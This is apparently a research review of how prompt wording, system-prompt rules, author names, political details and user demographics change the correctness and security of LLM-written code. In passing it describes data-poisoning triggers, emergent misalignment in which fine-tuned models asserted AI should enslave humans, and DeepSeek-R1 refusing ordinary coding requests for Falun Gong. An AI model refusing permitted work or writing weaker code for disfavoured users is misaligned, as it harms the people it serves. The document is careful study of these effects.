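Developers can also change the system prompt, the general instructions that accompany every request. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) started with a system prompt that only asked for working code and added one rule at a time. The rules were to follow the given function signature, to handle invalid input, to think through the task before writing, and to cover enough edge cases to pass any tests. The prompts ranged from 21 to 117 tokens.

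They tested four models on 230 Java tasks and 230 Python tasks. These are the pass@1 rates for Java at temperature 0, with no examples in the prompt:

| Model | No rules | + signature | + invalid input | + think first | + edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.6% | 35.7% | 27.4% | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 35.7% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.4% | 37.4% | 41.7% | 42.6% | 39.6% |
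| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6% | 42.2% | 37.8% | 40.4% | 40.0% |

Only four of the 16 differences from the first column were significant. The smallest model did worse with each of the three longest prompts, and the 32B model did better when told to think first. None of the differences in Python was significant.

These longer prompts also add requirements, such as a rule about invalid input. A small model may focus on checks that the tests don't require, or make a mistake in them. More detail can therefore improve one model's code and make another's worse.

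The rules mattered much more when the prompt also contained three worked examples. With the same three examples for every Java task and no rules, the 32B model's pass rate fell from 37.4% to 7.0%. Adding the rule about the function signature raised it to 17.0%, and adding the rule about invalid input raised it further to 29.6%. When the software instead chose examples that resembled each task, the model scored 17.8% without rules and 36.1% with those two rules.

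The examples may have led the model to use the wrong function signature or format, and the rules may have corrected this. Python scores hardly changed in any of these conditions. Cheng and Mastropaolo conclude that Java is more sensitive to the system prompt, but the Java and Python tests also used different tasks and retrieved examples from different collections, and either difference could explain some of the gap.

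### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. The 46% for Copilot is the share of paraphrases that changed the code in any way, and the number of methods that passed their tests rose slightly. Code Roulette measured only changes in structure. Both results are consistent with a study that finds a drop of only a few points in pass@1.

The effect of rewording probably depends most on how much it changes the meaning. On the same HumanEval tasks and models, the average loss was about 1 point for typographical noise, 7.1 for vaguer words and 11.8 for a deleted requirement. It is sometimes hard to separate a change in wording from a change in information. A function name can contain half the specification, and "list" and "set" may be synonyms in everyday English but are different data structures in programming.

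How easily a model can compensate for vague wording depends on the benchmark. Worked examples and a format specification can make up for a vague sentence, and a model may recognise a familiar exercise from very little text. An open-ended task provides fewer clues. The average change in pass rate also depends on the model's starting pass rate. A model that starts at 96% can hardly gain from a rewording, while one that starts at 50% can offset losses on some tasks with gains on others.

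Odd vocabulary usually harms stronger models less. In the student prompts, 21 substitutions harmed the smallest model and four harmed GPT-4o mini. Vaguer wording lowered HumanEval scores by similar amounts, 7.9 points for CodeLlama-7B and 6.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, but CodeLlama lost 21% of its correct solutions and Sonnet only 7%. The strongest models in these single-request experiments date from 2025, so current ones may be even less sensitive.

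Being more capable helps a model less when the request leaves out a requirement. GPT-4o succeeded with 46% of the student prompts that were missing a clue, far more than the Llama models, presumably because it guessed the missing part more often. But deleting a requirement from HumanEval problems lowered the scores of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by 9.7 points each, more than it lowered CodeLlama-7B's. A capable model can work out that "the typical distance from the average" probably means the standard deviation, but it can't tell from those words whether to divide by 8 or by 7.

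## Can irrelevant details about the user or the setting make code less secure?

Some requests mention who is asking or who will use the program, such as a junior developer from Brazil or a bank in Tibet. The best-known evidence that such details can make code less secure comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The model often refused to write code for certain groups, but the published figures are too uncertain to show that its code became less secure when a prompt mentioned Tibet. A large test that varied the user's nationality, gender and experience found no pattern in the security of two other models' code.

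### Author names in an early Copilot test

Pearce (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave GitHub Copilot a database task that invites SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command where the program expects ordinary text:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")   # vulnerable
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))       # secure
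```

The first line pastes the name into the command, so an attacker can enter a "name" that changes what the command does. The second sends the name separately, so the database treats it only as data.

*In Need of 'Pair' Review* (Pearce, 2022) tested 17 variations of a prompt. With the unchanged prompt, 6 of 25 programs were vulnerable. The count was 4 of 25 when the file listed Andrey Petrov, lead author of a popular Python library, as its author, and 11 of 24 when it listed Hammond Pearce, the study's lead author.

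An exact test of the difference between the two names gives a p-value of about 0.03, but with 17 variations there are many pairs to compare, and a difference this large could appear by chance. Neither name differs significantly from the unchanged prompt (p = 0.14 for Pearce's own name). These counts are too small to establish that a respected name leads to better code, though the effect is plausible for a model trained to continue files.

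Other variations changed the comments, for example by adding a note that someone had fixed an SQL injection flaw. Some put a vulnerable function above the task. In later work, *SoK* (2025) found that modern models resist copying a flaw from a single example, but the coding agents that Sun and colleagues tested often copied flaws from existing projects. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of the original study and found that Copilot had improved since 2021 on some kinds of flaw.

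### What CrowdStrike tested

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a much larger experiment. The team wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography, and varied only the system prompt. The basic prompt was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Other prompts added a setting, a political detail or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

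CrowdStrike tested 121 configurations, which matches 13 named organisations plus every combination of 12 settings and 9 political options, where each list includes "none". The model answered each task five times per configuration, for 250 answers each and 30,250 in total. CrowdStrike ran the full model directly from its published weights, so a filter in DeepSeek's app or online service can't explain the results.

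A second language model scored the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike checked this model against a person's scores for 85 of the answers and found that it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with the basic prompt and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned "an industrial control system based in Tibet". It also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in western China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China has banned), but it doesn't publish average rates for these groups or name the statistical test.

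### The payment code and the community app

CrowdStrike illustrates the effect with two examples. In the first, as The Hacker News describes it, the model had to write PHP code to handle PayPal payment notifications for a financial institution based in Tibet. The program hard-coded secret values, read user data unsafely and wasn't valid PHP. With the basic prompt, which mentions neither a financial institution nor Tibet, the model wrote a secure program. CrowdStrike shows only one program for the Tibetan institution, so the difference could be sampling noise. If it isn't, either detail could be responsible.

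In the second example, a follow-up, CrowdStrike used a longer prompt with several political details. It requested an app in which members of a Uyghur community could create accounts and an administrator could see all users. The app worked, but it never checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the programs, the protection for stored passwords was weak or missing.

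A similar request for a football fan club also produced flawed programs, though CrowdStrike considered the flaws far less severe. CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of runs or a rate for the football version. VentureBeat overstated CrowdStrike's finding when it reported that the flaws "disappeared" in a neutral version.

### How certain is the increase?

CrowdStrike calls the rise from 19% to 27.2% an increase of "almost 50%". The relative increase is 43%. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points, or about 20 more vulnerable programs out of 250.

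If all the programs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.272 \times 0.728 + 0.19 \times 0.81}{250}} \approx 0.0375$$

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 7.4 points, so the data are consistent with an increase of 1 to 16 points.

This comparison also changes two things at once, the industrial control system and its location. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which summarises a Washington Post article on the research, gives a rate of 22.8% for an industrial control system with no location. That is exactly 57 programs out of 250, so it probably comes from the same experiment. The same calculation can then separate the two details:

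| Comparison | Difference | 95% range | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet (27.2%) and basic prompt (19%) | 8.2 points | 0.8 to 15.6 | 0.03 |
| Control system (22.8%) and basic prompt (19%) | 3.8 points | −3.3 to 10.9 | 0.30 |
| Control system in Tibet (27.2%) and control system (22.8%) | 4.4 points | −3.2 to 12.0 | 0.26 |

The mention of Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

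The programs aren't independent, because each task appears five times in every configuration, so the evidence could be stronger or weaker than the table suggests. It is stronger if the extra vulnerable programs are spread over many tasks, because both configurations use the same tasks and differences in difficulty cancel out. But the 20 extra vulnerable programs could also come from just four tasks that went from secure in all five runs to vulnerable in all five. If each task were equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction 12.5% of the time. Only the results for each task could show which case is closer to the truth.

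The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. If none of the 120 modified prompts had a real effect, about six would still differ from the basic prompt at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0004, far below 0.03. Under the same simple assumptions, the highest of 120 rates would typically be about 25% even if every true rate were 19%. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out an especially bad result, because the company gave a rate for only one very specific scenario.

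The full data could provide a much better test. Twelve configurations mention Tibet, one for each setting, with 3,000 answers in total. Comparing these with the 3,000 answers for the same settings without a political detail would reduce the margin of error to about 2 points, before accounting for repeated tasks. CrowdStrike may have based its statement about Tibet on such a comparison, but it hasn't published the figures.

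The experiment also includes a useful control condition, "based in the USA". This is necessary because even meaningless edits can affect security, as *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) showed with small random changes to the prompts of open-weight models. The prompts for a control system in Tibet and one in the USA are equally long, so comparing their results would come closer to isolating the effect of the political detail. Tom's Hardware reports that code for American clients was the most secure in the tests, but gives no rate.

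### Do the two rates count the same thing?

CrowdStrike describes the 19% as "vulnerable code" and the 27.2% as code with "severe vulnerabilities". If the second rate used a stricter standard, the real increase would be larger than 8.2 points. Both rates more likely use the same standard, since CrowdStrike compares them directly. But the company doesn't state which scores count as vulnerable, so the additional vulnerable programs may have had moderate flaws.

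The check of the judge raises another question. Besides the 91% accuracy, CrowdStrike reports an F1 score of 0.89. The usual formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of vulnerable programs the judge caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of vulnerable programs it missed. An accuracy of 91% on 85 answers means 8 errors, and an F1 score of 0.89 then requires a TP of about 32. The human rater must therefore have classed roughly 32 to 40 of the 85 answers as vulnerable, or 38% to 47%, well above both published rates. The sample may have included answers from weaker models, or CrowdStrike may have averaged the F1 score over secure and vulnerable code, which would give a lower share. Another possibility is that the check used a different standard from the main results.

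If the judge makes random errors equally often in both conditions, a real difference will usually look smaller, but a judge whose ratings are affected by the word "Tibet" could create a difference where none exists. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge was given the system prompt, and the programs may have mentioned Tibet in names or comments. Giving the judge identical code with and without the word would show whether it affects the ratings. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) uses the same approach for other cues, such as a note claiming that one of two identical programs is a refined version of the other.

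CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from publicity about insecure AI models. It presents results from only one named developer, DeepSeek, and describes its two Western comparison models only by size and type. It reports the Western models' results for the basic prompt but not for the political ones, so readers can't tell whether they also wrote less secure code for an industrial control system in Tibet. Uren says one Western open model produced insecure code for the basic prompt 16% of the time, close to DeepSeek's 19%.

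### Refusals

The evidence on refusals is much stronger. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. With hundreds of answers, a gap that large can't be due to chance. In some cases, the model's visible reasoning described the group as sensitive and then included a detailed plan for the program, but the final answer was only a short apology. There was no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model.

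Tom's Hardware reports that the model refused 61% of requests on behalf of the Islamic State. When it did write code for an industrial control system run by the group, 42.1% of the code was flawed, compared with 22.8% when the prompt named no group. The gap is much larger than the one for Tibet. But a request from a terrorist group warrants different treatment, so the group's name is not an irrelevant detail.

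Refusals also complicate the comparison of security rates. If the model refuses some tasks more often than others, the remaining programs cover a different mix of tasks. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it counted refusals. Users can at least see a refusal, but they may not notice a missing login check.

Newer Chinese models are still politically sensitive. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) asked models to write political texts and found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of requests based on factual criticism of China. The benchmark doesn't cover code, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of CrowdStrike's test on DeepSeek's newer models.

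### A failed replication

The LessWrong user gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four attempts to reproduce the effect with DeepSeek-R1:

- The first used 20 tasks with five answers each, two of CrowdStrike's political details and a control, and had a model judge score security from 1 to 5.
- The second replaced the scores with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code was vulnerable to SQL injection.
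- The third tested whether the model could still solve ordinary programming problems.
- The fourth used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark that relies on a static analyser and not on a model judge.

None of them showed a noticeable difference between the political prompts and the control. In the third, the model solved problems normally even when the prompt described an employer that promoted Falun Gong ideology. It started to refuse only when the prompt also linked the employer to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

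These experiments are weak evidence against CrowdStrike's claim because they were small. If the true rates of vulnerable code were 19% and 27.2%, a comparison of 100 programs with 100 others would find a significant difference only about 28% of the time. With 282 programs on each side, it would find one about 64% of the time. In the first attempt, the judge also rated 85% of the control programs vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who suspected false alarms read the answers and concluded that the code really was insecure. The gap between 85% and CrowdStrike's 19% suggests that the choice of tasks and the scoring standard affect the measured rate far more than the political details do.

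### Emergent misalignment as an explanation

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish a cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It points to Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to follow these rules may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which may then make its responses worse in general, including its code.

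CrowdStrike suggests that this could be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes unrelated behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models, or trained them further, to write insecure code. According to a summary that Willison (2025) quotes, the models also gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reproduced this effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families.

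In these experiments, training on insecure code caused bad behaviour elsewhere. For CrowdStrike's explanation to hold, the reverse would have to happen, with political training causing insecure code, and only when certain words appear. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that training on bad medical or financial advice also caused emergent misalignment, so the training doesn't have to involve code. But that doesn't show that political training causes emergent misalignment or makes code less secure.

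*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 that is linked to agreement with Chinese government positions, and measured its effect on answers to 30 political questions. Researchers could test CrowdStrike's explanation by strengthening this pattern while the model writes code. If the code became less secure, the explanation would be more convincing.

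Tom's Hardware lists other possible explanations, including deliberate sabotage and a shortage of training material from places such as Tibet. DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post's request for comment when that article appeared.

### The user's nationality, gender and experience

In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested how details about the user affect the code written by two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The prompt told the model that it was assisting a developer and gave the developer's country (Brazil, India or Spain), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and years of experience (one or seven). Each model attempted the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems once with each of the 18 combinations and once with a neutral prompt.

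| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the neutral prompt | 67.6% | 36.7% |
| Correct with a description, on average | 66.0% | 41.2% |
| Security warnings from Bandit | 40 in about 20,000 programs | 916 in 16,117 programs |

Nearly all the warnings from Bandit, the static analyser used in the study of pressure and flattery, were of low severity, and they were not systematically linked to the descriptions. But competition problems rarely involve passwords, databases or web pages, so they offer few chances to write insecure code. The result is therefore weak evidence about the kind of tasks that CrowdStrike used.

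The descriptions had opposite effects on the two models' correctness. For Gemini, only one of the 18, a junior non-binary developer from India, significantly reduced correctness after correction for multiple comparisons. With that description, Gemini failed 78 problems that it solved with the neutral prompt, and solved 40 that it failed with the neutral prompt. GPT-OSS wrote significantly more correct programs with all 18 descriptions.

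Missing answers may explain much of that improvement. GPT-OSS often ran out of space before it finished reasoning, which left 275 answers missing with the neutral prompt and 177 to 228 with the descriptions. The published rates are consistent with counting missing answers as failures. Among completed answers, about 49.6% were correct with the neutral prompt and 51.0% with a description, a gap of 1.4 points instead of 4.5. This comparison is only approximate, because the missing answers were mostly to hard problems.

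All 18 comparisons for each model also rely on a single run of the neutral prompt, so an unusually good or bad run would shift every comparison in the same direction. The study had no control prompt with an equally long but impersonal description, so some of the differences may come from the added text itself rather than the personal details.

The descriptions had a clearer effect on style. Gemini often greeted the user in Portuguese, Spanish or Hindi, and its code scored lower on a standard index of maintainability for all 18 descriptions, especially those of junior developers. The paper's abstract describes the effects on maintainability as negligible, but two in its detailed results are large by conventional thresholds. GPT-OSS showed no significant change. Gupta and colleagues caution that text in the user's language can lower a file's score by lengthening it, so part of Gemini's drop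 may not reflect the code itself.

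## Why do surface cues have these effects?

A surface cue can change the probability of every token that follows it, but that alone doesn't explain why one cue makes a particular library more likely or why another leads to a bug. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which could all be true at once. They have tested few of them directly, partly because the companies that make the leading models rarely publish their training data.

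### A cue changes which training text matters

Training adjusts a model so that its predictions match the text it has seen. Suppose that this text includes 1,000 files that compute a standard deviation, and sort them by the library they import first. The numbers are invented:

| First import | Files that call `np.std` | Files that call pandas' `.std()` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 570 | 30 | 600 |
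| pandas | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

A model that matched these files exactly would give these probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

$$P(\text{np.std}) = 0.65 \qquad P(\text{np.std} \mid \text{NumPy first}) = \frac{570}{600} = 0.95 \qquad P(\text{np.std} \mid \text{pandas first}) = \frac{80}{400} = 0.20$$

The task is the same in every file, but the chance of getting NumPy's formula is 20% with a pandas import and 95% without one. A weaker cue can affect the code by making a stronger cue more likely. If the word "table" in a request raises the chance of a pandas import from 40% to 60%, the chance of `np.std` falls from 65% to 50% (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50). A real model's predictions depend on context in a similar way, although it doesn't look up counts like these and can respond to combinations it has never seen.

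The study of language preferences by Twist and colleagues contains a likely example of a weak cue. One of its six benchmarks, AixBench, has reference solutions in Java. The team removed every task that named a programming language, but all eight models still wrote Java for at least 18% of the remaining AixBench tasks, compared with at most 13% on any other benchmark. Two Claude models used Java more often than Python on these tasks. The task descriptions presumably resembled the text that usually accompanies Java code, though nobody tested which words were responsible.

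Some cues that should matter have no measurable effect. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on filling in missing calls to PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Describing the missing function without naming it raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the exact library version did not raise it further. The version could only have helped with about one in six of the functions tested, because the others had not changed between versions.

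Cipollone and colleagues blame training data that mix many versions of a library without distinguishing them. A version number is a useful cue only if the training text connects different versions with different calls. Most source files don't state the version beside each call, which may be why models learn so little from version numbers.

### Frequency and the Python default

The simplest explanation for a library preference is that models use what they have seen most often. This fits their heavy use of NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, but it explains their preference for Python less well. Twist and colleagues point out that Python only became the language with the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, so an even sample of public code should produce a more balanced mix of languages than the 90% to 97% Python they observed. They conjecture that model developers either select extra Python for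 training or encourage its use afterwards.

Another possibility is that Python's share of the text that resembles the request matters, rather than its share of all code. Short English questions followed by one self-contained function may be in Python far more often than files from large business systems are. Nobody has published the counts that would settle this.

A low temperature can also enlarge Python's lead, but it can't be the main reason for that lead. The closed models in the study ran at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and they still used Python for at least about 90% of tasks.

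Zhang and colleagues also had no access to training data, so they used market share as a stand-in for how often each service appears in it. Market share did not explain why Azure was so rare in generated code. This is only weak evidence against the frequency explanation, because a service can have many customers but little public example code.

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) takes the change from Prisma to Drizzle between Claude models as a sign that the mix of training data shapes models' preferences. It may well do so, but other parts of the training could also have changed between those models. Outdated version numbers are clearer evidence of the training data's influence. *YUL* (2026) notes that agents can request an old release of a package because they recall it from training text that ends at a fixed date.

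Frequency in the training data might also explain why models import libraries that a task doesn't need. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a study of how small language models call tools, concludes that training on a lot of code made one model likely to start its answers with a bracketed list of names and values, without teaching it when that format was appropriate. A habit of importing NumPy could arise in the same way, but the paper didn't study libraries.

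### What post-training might add

After learning from a large body of text, a model usually goes through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) describes how developers often use a stronger model to write the example requests and answers for this stage. If that model always plots with Matplotlib, the new model will be trained on many answers that use Matplotlib. Defaults could pass from one model to the next in this way, although the paper doesn't test this.

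*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that post-training on people's preferences tended to substantially reduce variety in the wording and syntax of programs. But the valid programs varied more in what they did than those from models without post-training, largely because the quality of the answers improved. These measures don't show whether the models also used a narrower range of libraries.

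*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (Kumar, Maity and colleagues, 2026) compares five open models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Its prompts end with a label such as `# language: python`. Its score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the total probability of tokens that typically start code in Rust, C# or PHP minus that of tokens that start Python code. Changing the label from Python to the other language moved the score by about 1.6 before tuning, and the shift was 12% larger on average after tuning.

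The paper describes this as a stronger language preference, but a model that responds more strongly to a label has become better at following the label, which is different from preferring Python when there isn't one. On ten requests with no label, the scores leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 combinations of model and language, but mostly by very little. Even these results are hard to interpret, because if a reply to "Write a function that adds two numbers" starts with an English sentence, the score will be near zero whichever language the code is in.

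Whether post-training rewards particular libraries therefore remains a conjecture. So does CrowdStrike's suggestion that political training made DeepSeek's code less secure through emergent misalignment.

### Familiar words and remembered solutions

GPT-4o has reproduced historical Java bugs word for word, which shows that models memorise code. It is less certain that a familiar word in a request can make a model recall a solution that doesn't fit. The researchers suspected this when Qwen handled "currency" and "resource" differently, but nobody traced the faulty program to a source.

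Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for a mechanism in models' attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of the text. When they translated the heads' outputs into words, some heads' outputs described the task. For a question about Japan's capital, for example, one head's output corresponded to "cities". On average, 73% of the heads that described the task were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or a few examples.

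Prompts that led to correct answers activated the heads more strongly. To test whether this stronger activation helped cause the correct answers, the team took prompts that had failed and replaced the heads' activity with an amplified average from successful prompts. Some of the failed prompts then led to correct answers.

When the signal for the task is weak, a model may answer with a familiar association instead. Asked which company makes the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, it may name the film rather than Dodge. This resembles the proposed explanation for why models choose algorithms badly, but the tasks studied here mostly had answers of a word or two.

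Some of the apparent failures also occurred where the examples fit more than one rule. In one task, the examples were `[2, 5] → 2` and `[3, 4] → 4`, so the rule had to be "pick the even number". The model got 94% right. When the second example became `[4, 3] → 4`, the rule could also be "pick the first number", and accuracy fell to zero. Yang and colleagues count those answers as wrong, even though both rules fit the examples.

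### Can a cue derail the plan?

Many models write out a plan before the code, and a cue that changes the plan may change everything after it. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, from April 2026, looked for the points where this happens. It used 210 difficult Python problems and 298 tasks from BigCodeBench. Each task appeared in its original form and with seven kinds of change, such as typos, synonyms, and translation into another language and back. The models wrote either the code alone or pseudocode (an informal outline) followed by the code.

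The detailed analysis covers 325,120 answers from two small open models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At each token, the study calculated the entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.08. The study noted where the entropy first rose sharply and how far this was from three "anchors":

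- the start of the code
- the first mention in the outline of a name that the code later uses at least twice
- the first keyword that gives the code its structure, such as `def`, `for` or `if`

Without an outline, the first spike in entropy usually came in the first tenth of the answer. With an outline, spikes were more spread out and tended to cluster around the start of the code and the first structural keyword. The study also reports that perturbations made some outlines longer and repetitive, made others drift between incompatible readings of the task, and shortened others as the model committed early to what the paper calls a "rigid solution template". Early commitment could fix a failing answer or break a correct one.

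The paper's theory is that perturbations disrupt the model at the anchors and the damage then spreads, but its statistics offer little support. None of the seven perturbations significantly moved the spikes relative to the anchors. The paper presents this as evidence that the anchors are stable reference points, but the same result would appear if perturbations had no particular effect there. The type of change in the outline was only weakly linked to whether the program passed (Cramér's V = 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1). The paper doesn't report a planned test of whether different perturbations produced different types of change. It acknowledges that the anchors are not proven causes.

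The opening example has problems too. The program has to schedule tasks, each with a start time and a duration, by always choosing the shortest one waiting. Odd capital letters in the description changed Qwen's plan from a sorted queue to a step-by-step simulation. Both programs are wrong as printed, because the first ignores the start times and the second runs forever, since it never removes finished tasks. The answers were also random samples, so two answers to the same prompt might have differed just as much.

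### Changing the training data or the model's internal state

Researchers can test a cause more directly by changing it, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) did with training data. In one experiment, the researchers added a trigger phrase to some questions, replaced the answers with German translations, and trained GPT-3.5-turbo on a mixture of altered and normal examples. The aim was to make the model switch to German when the trigger appears. The number of altered examples that such attacks need is nearly constant, as the title indicates, so a phrase doesn't have to make up a fixed share of the training text to become a powerful cue.

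These triggers were artificial, and the experiment didn't involve code. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for libraries, which would involve training two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often they use pandas.

Activation steering leaves the training alone and changes the model's internal state while it writes. At each layer of the model, every token has a long list of numbers associated with it. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, averaged these numbers over prompts that called for PyTorch, and again over prompts that called for TensorFlow. The difference between the averages is a direction, v, which they added to the state h at one layer:

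$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The team tested five pairs of languages or libraries on three open models, with prompts that named neither option. Without steering, the models usually chose common options such as Python and NumPy. Steering shifted all three models towards the target, and CodeGemma-7B often switched almost completely. Steering sometimes overrode an explicit request for the other option. It induced common libraries more easily than rare ones such as CuPy, a version of NumPy for graphics processors. Strong steering made the output repetitive or incomplete, and the team didn't test whether the programs worked.

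Kumar and colleagues had less success: steering changed the most likely next token from Python to the target language in only 9 of 45 settings, and most of those 9 needed strengths at which the output could deteriorate. With one model, strong steering towards C# also put pieces of C# into unrelated answers. But their test was harder, because their prompts carried an explicit Python label and they altered only selected components, whereas Rahman's team altered the whole state at the layer that worked best.

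In models without instruction tuning, steering never worked when Kumar and colleagues kept up to 12 components, but it worked in 6 of 15 settings when they kept up to 40. A failure to find a simple switch for Python may therefore reflect how narrow the search was.

Yang and colleagues used the attention heads they had identified to steer a model between Python and JavaScript. In one example, amplifying the Python heads made the model write a Python solution inside the comments of a JavaScript function. With more amplification, it only repeated the word "Python".

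Together, these experiments show that a model's internal state encodes a preference for a language or library, and that changing this state can change the code the model writes for the same prompt. A cue in the request probably works by shifting the same state. Steering can't show how the preference formed, so these results are compatible with every explanation based on training.

### Why a model can recommend one tool and use another

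Requests for advice and requests for code resemble different kinds of text. "What is the best language for a fast trading platform?" resembles articles that compare languages, where C++ often comes first. "Write the initial code for a trading platform" resembles tutorials and example projects, many of them in Python. A model that predicts both kinds of text accurately could therefore recommend C++ and then write the platform in Python.

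This would explain why models often recommend one language and use another. It would also explain why this happens less when the model has to list the best languages before it writes, because the list becomes part of the text that the code continues. Twist and colleagues suggest that models lack a single store of knowledge about which tool suits which job, but they caution that their results don't identify a specific internal fault.

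### Does better reasoning make models less sensitive?

Writing out a plan doesn't reliably help. These are pass@1 rates from *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* on unaltered tasks, with the open models at temperature 0.5:

| Model | Tasks | Code only | Outline first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | Hard problems | 17.1% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Hard problems | 25.2% | 21.4% |
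| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | BigCodeBench | 7.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Hard problems | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | Hard problems | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Hard problems | 55.2% | 49.0% |

An outline also did not consistently make the open models less sensitive to rewording. Grammatical changes, such as "returned" for "returns", altered scores by an average of 10% without an outline and 22% with one. Translating the request into another language and back altered them by an average of 10% without an outline and 6% with one. These averages include both improvements and losses. GPT-5 models can also reason before they answer, so their results show the effect of requiring an outline, not of reasoning itself.

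Reasoning seems to help more when it addresses the choice being made, as it did with programming languages. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a general instruction to think step by step left the choice of providers as concentrated as before.

Odd vocabulary affects more capable models less, but they remain sensitive to other cues. GPT-5.6 Sol still copied security flaws from nearby code. In *LibEvoBench*, the largest of three Qwen3.5 models scored higher than the smaller ones, but its accuracy on functions that had changed fell just as steeply with newer library versions. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on changed functions than on unchanged ones. Cipollone and colleagues turned extended reasoning off, so models that reason first might do better.

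They doubt that access to documentation alone would solve the problem. An agent looks something up when it detects that it lacks the answer, but a familiar function that still runs doesn't prompt a check.

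## What does this mean for people who use code assistants, and what helps?

Two developers who give the same model the same job in different words can get programs of different reliability. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, GPT-4o's pass@1 ranged from 47.1% to 57.5% across 32 versions of the prompt. Some of that gap is chance, because the best and worst of 32 scores would differ even if all the prompts were equally good. But a developer with a better prompt may get several more working functions out of every hundred, and neither developer can see what the other's wording would have produced.

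The same figures are also a concern for anyone who chooses a model from a benchmark. If a benchmark had used only one of those prompts, the choice of prompt would have determined which of the two scores GPT-4o received, and whether a rival model with 52% looked better or worse than it.

Coding agents can also add packages that nobody asked for. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two coding agents build the same web applications with and without a paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph didn't ask for any new packages, but the applications built with it listed roughly twice as many direct dependencies on average.

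### Packages that don't exist

Sometimes a model imports a package that nobody has ever published. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, give the example of a developer who asks for Python code to make a password safe to store and receives this:

```python
import securehashlib
securehashlib.secure_hash(password, rounds=10000)
```

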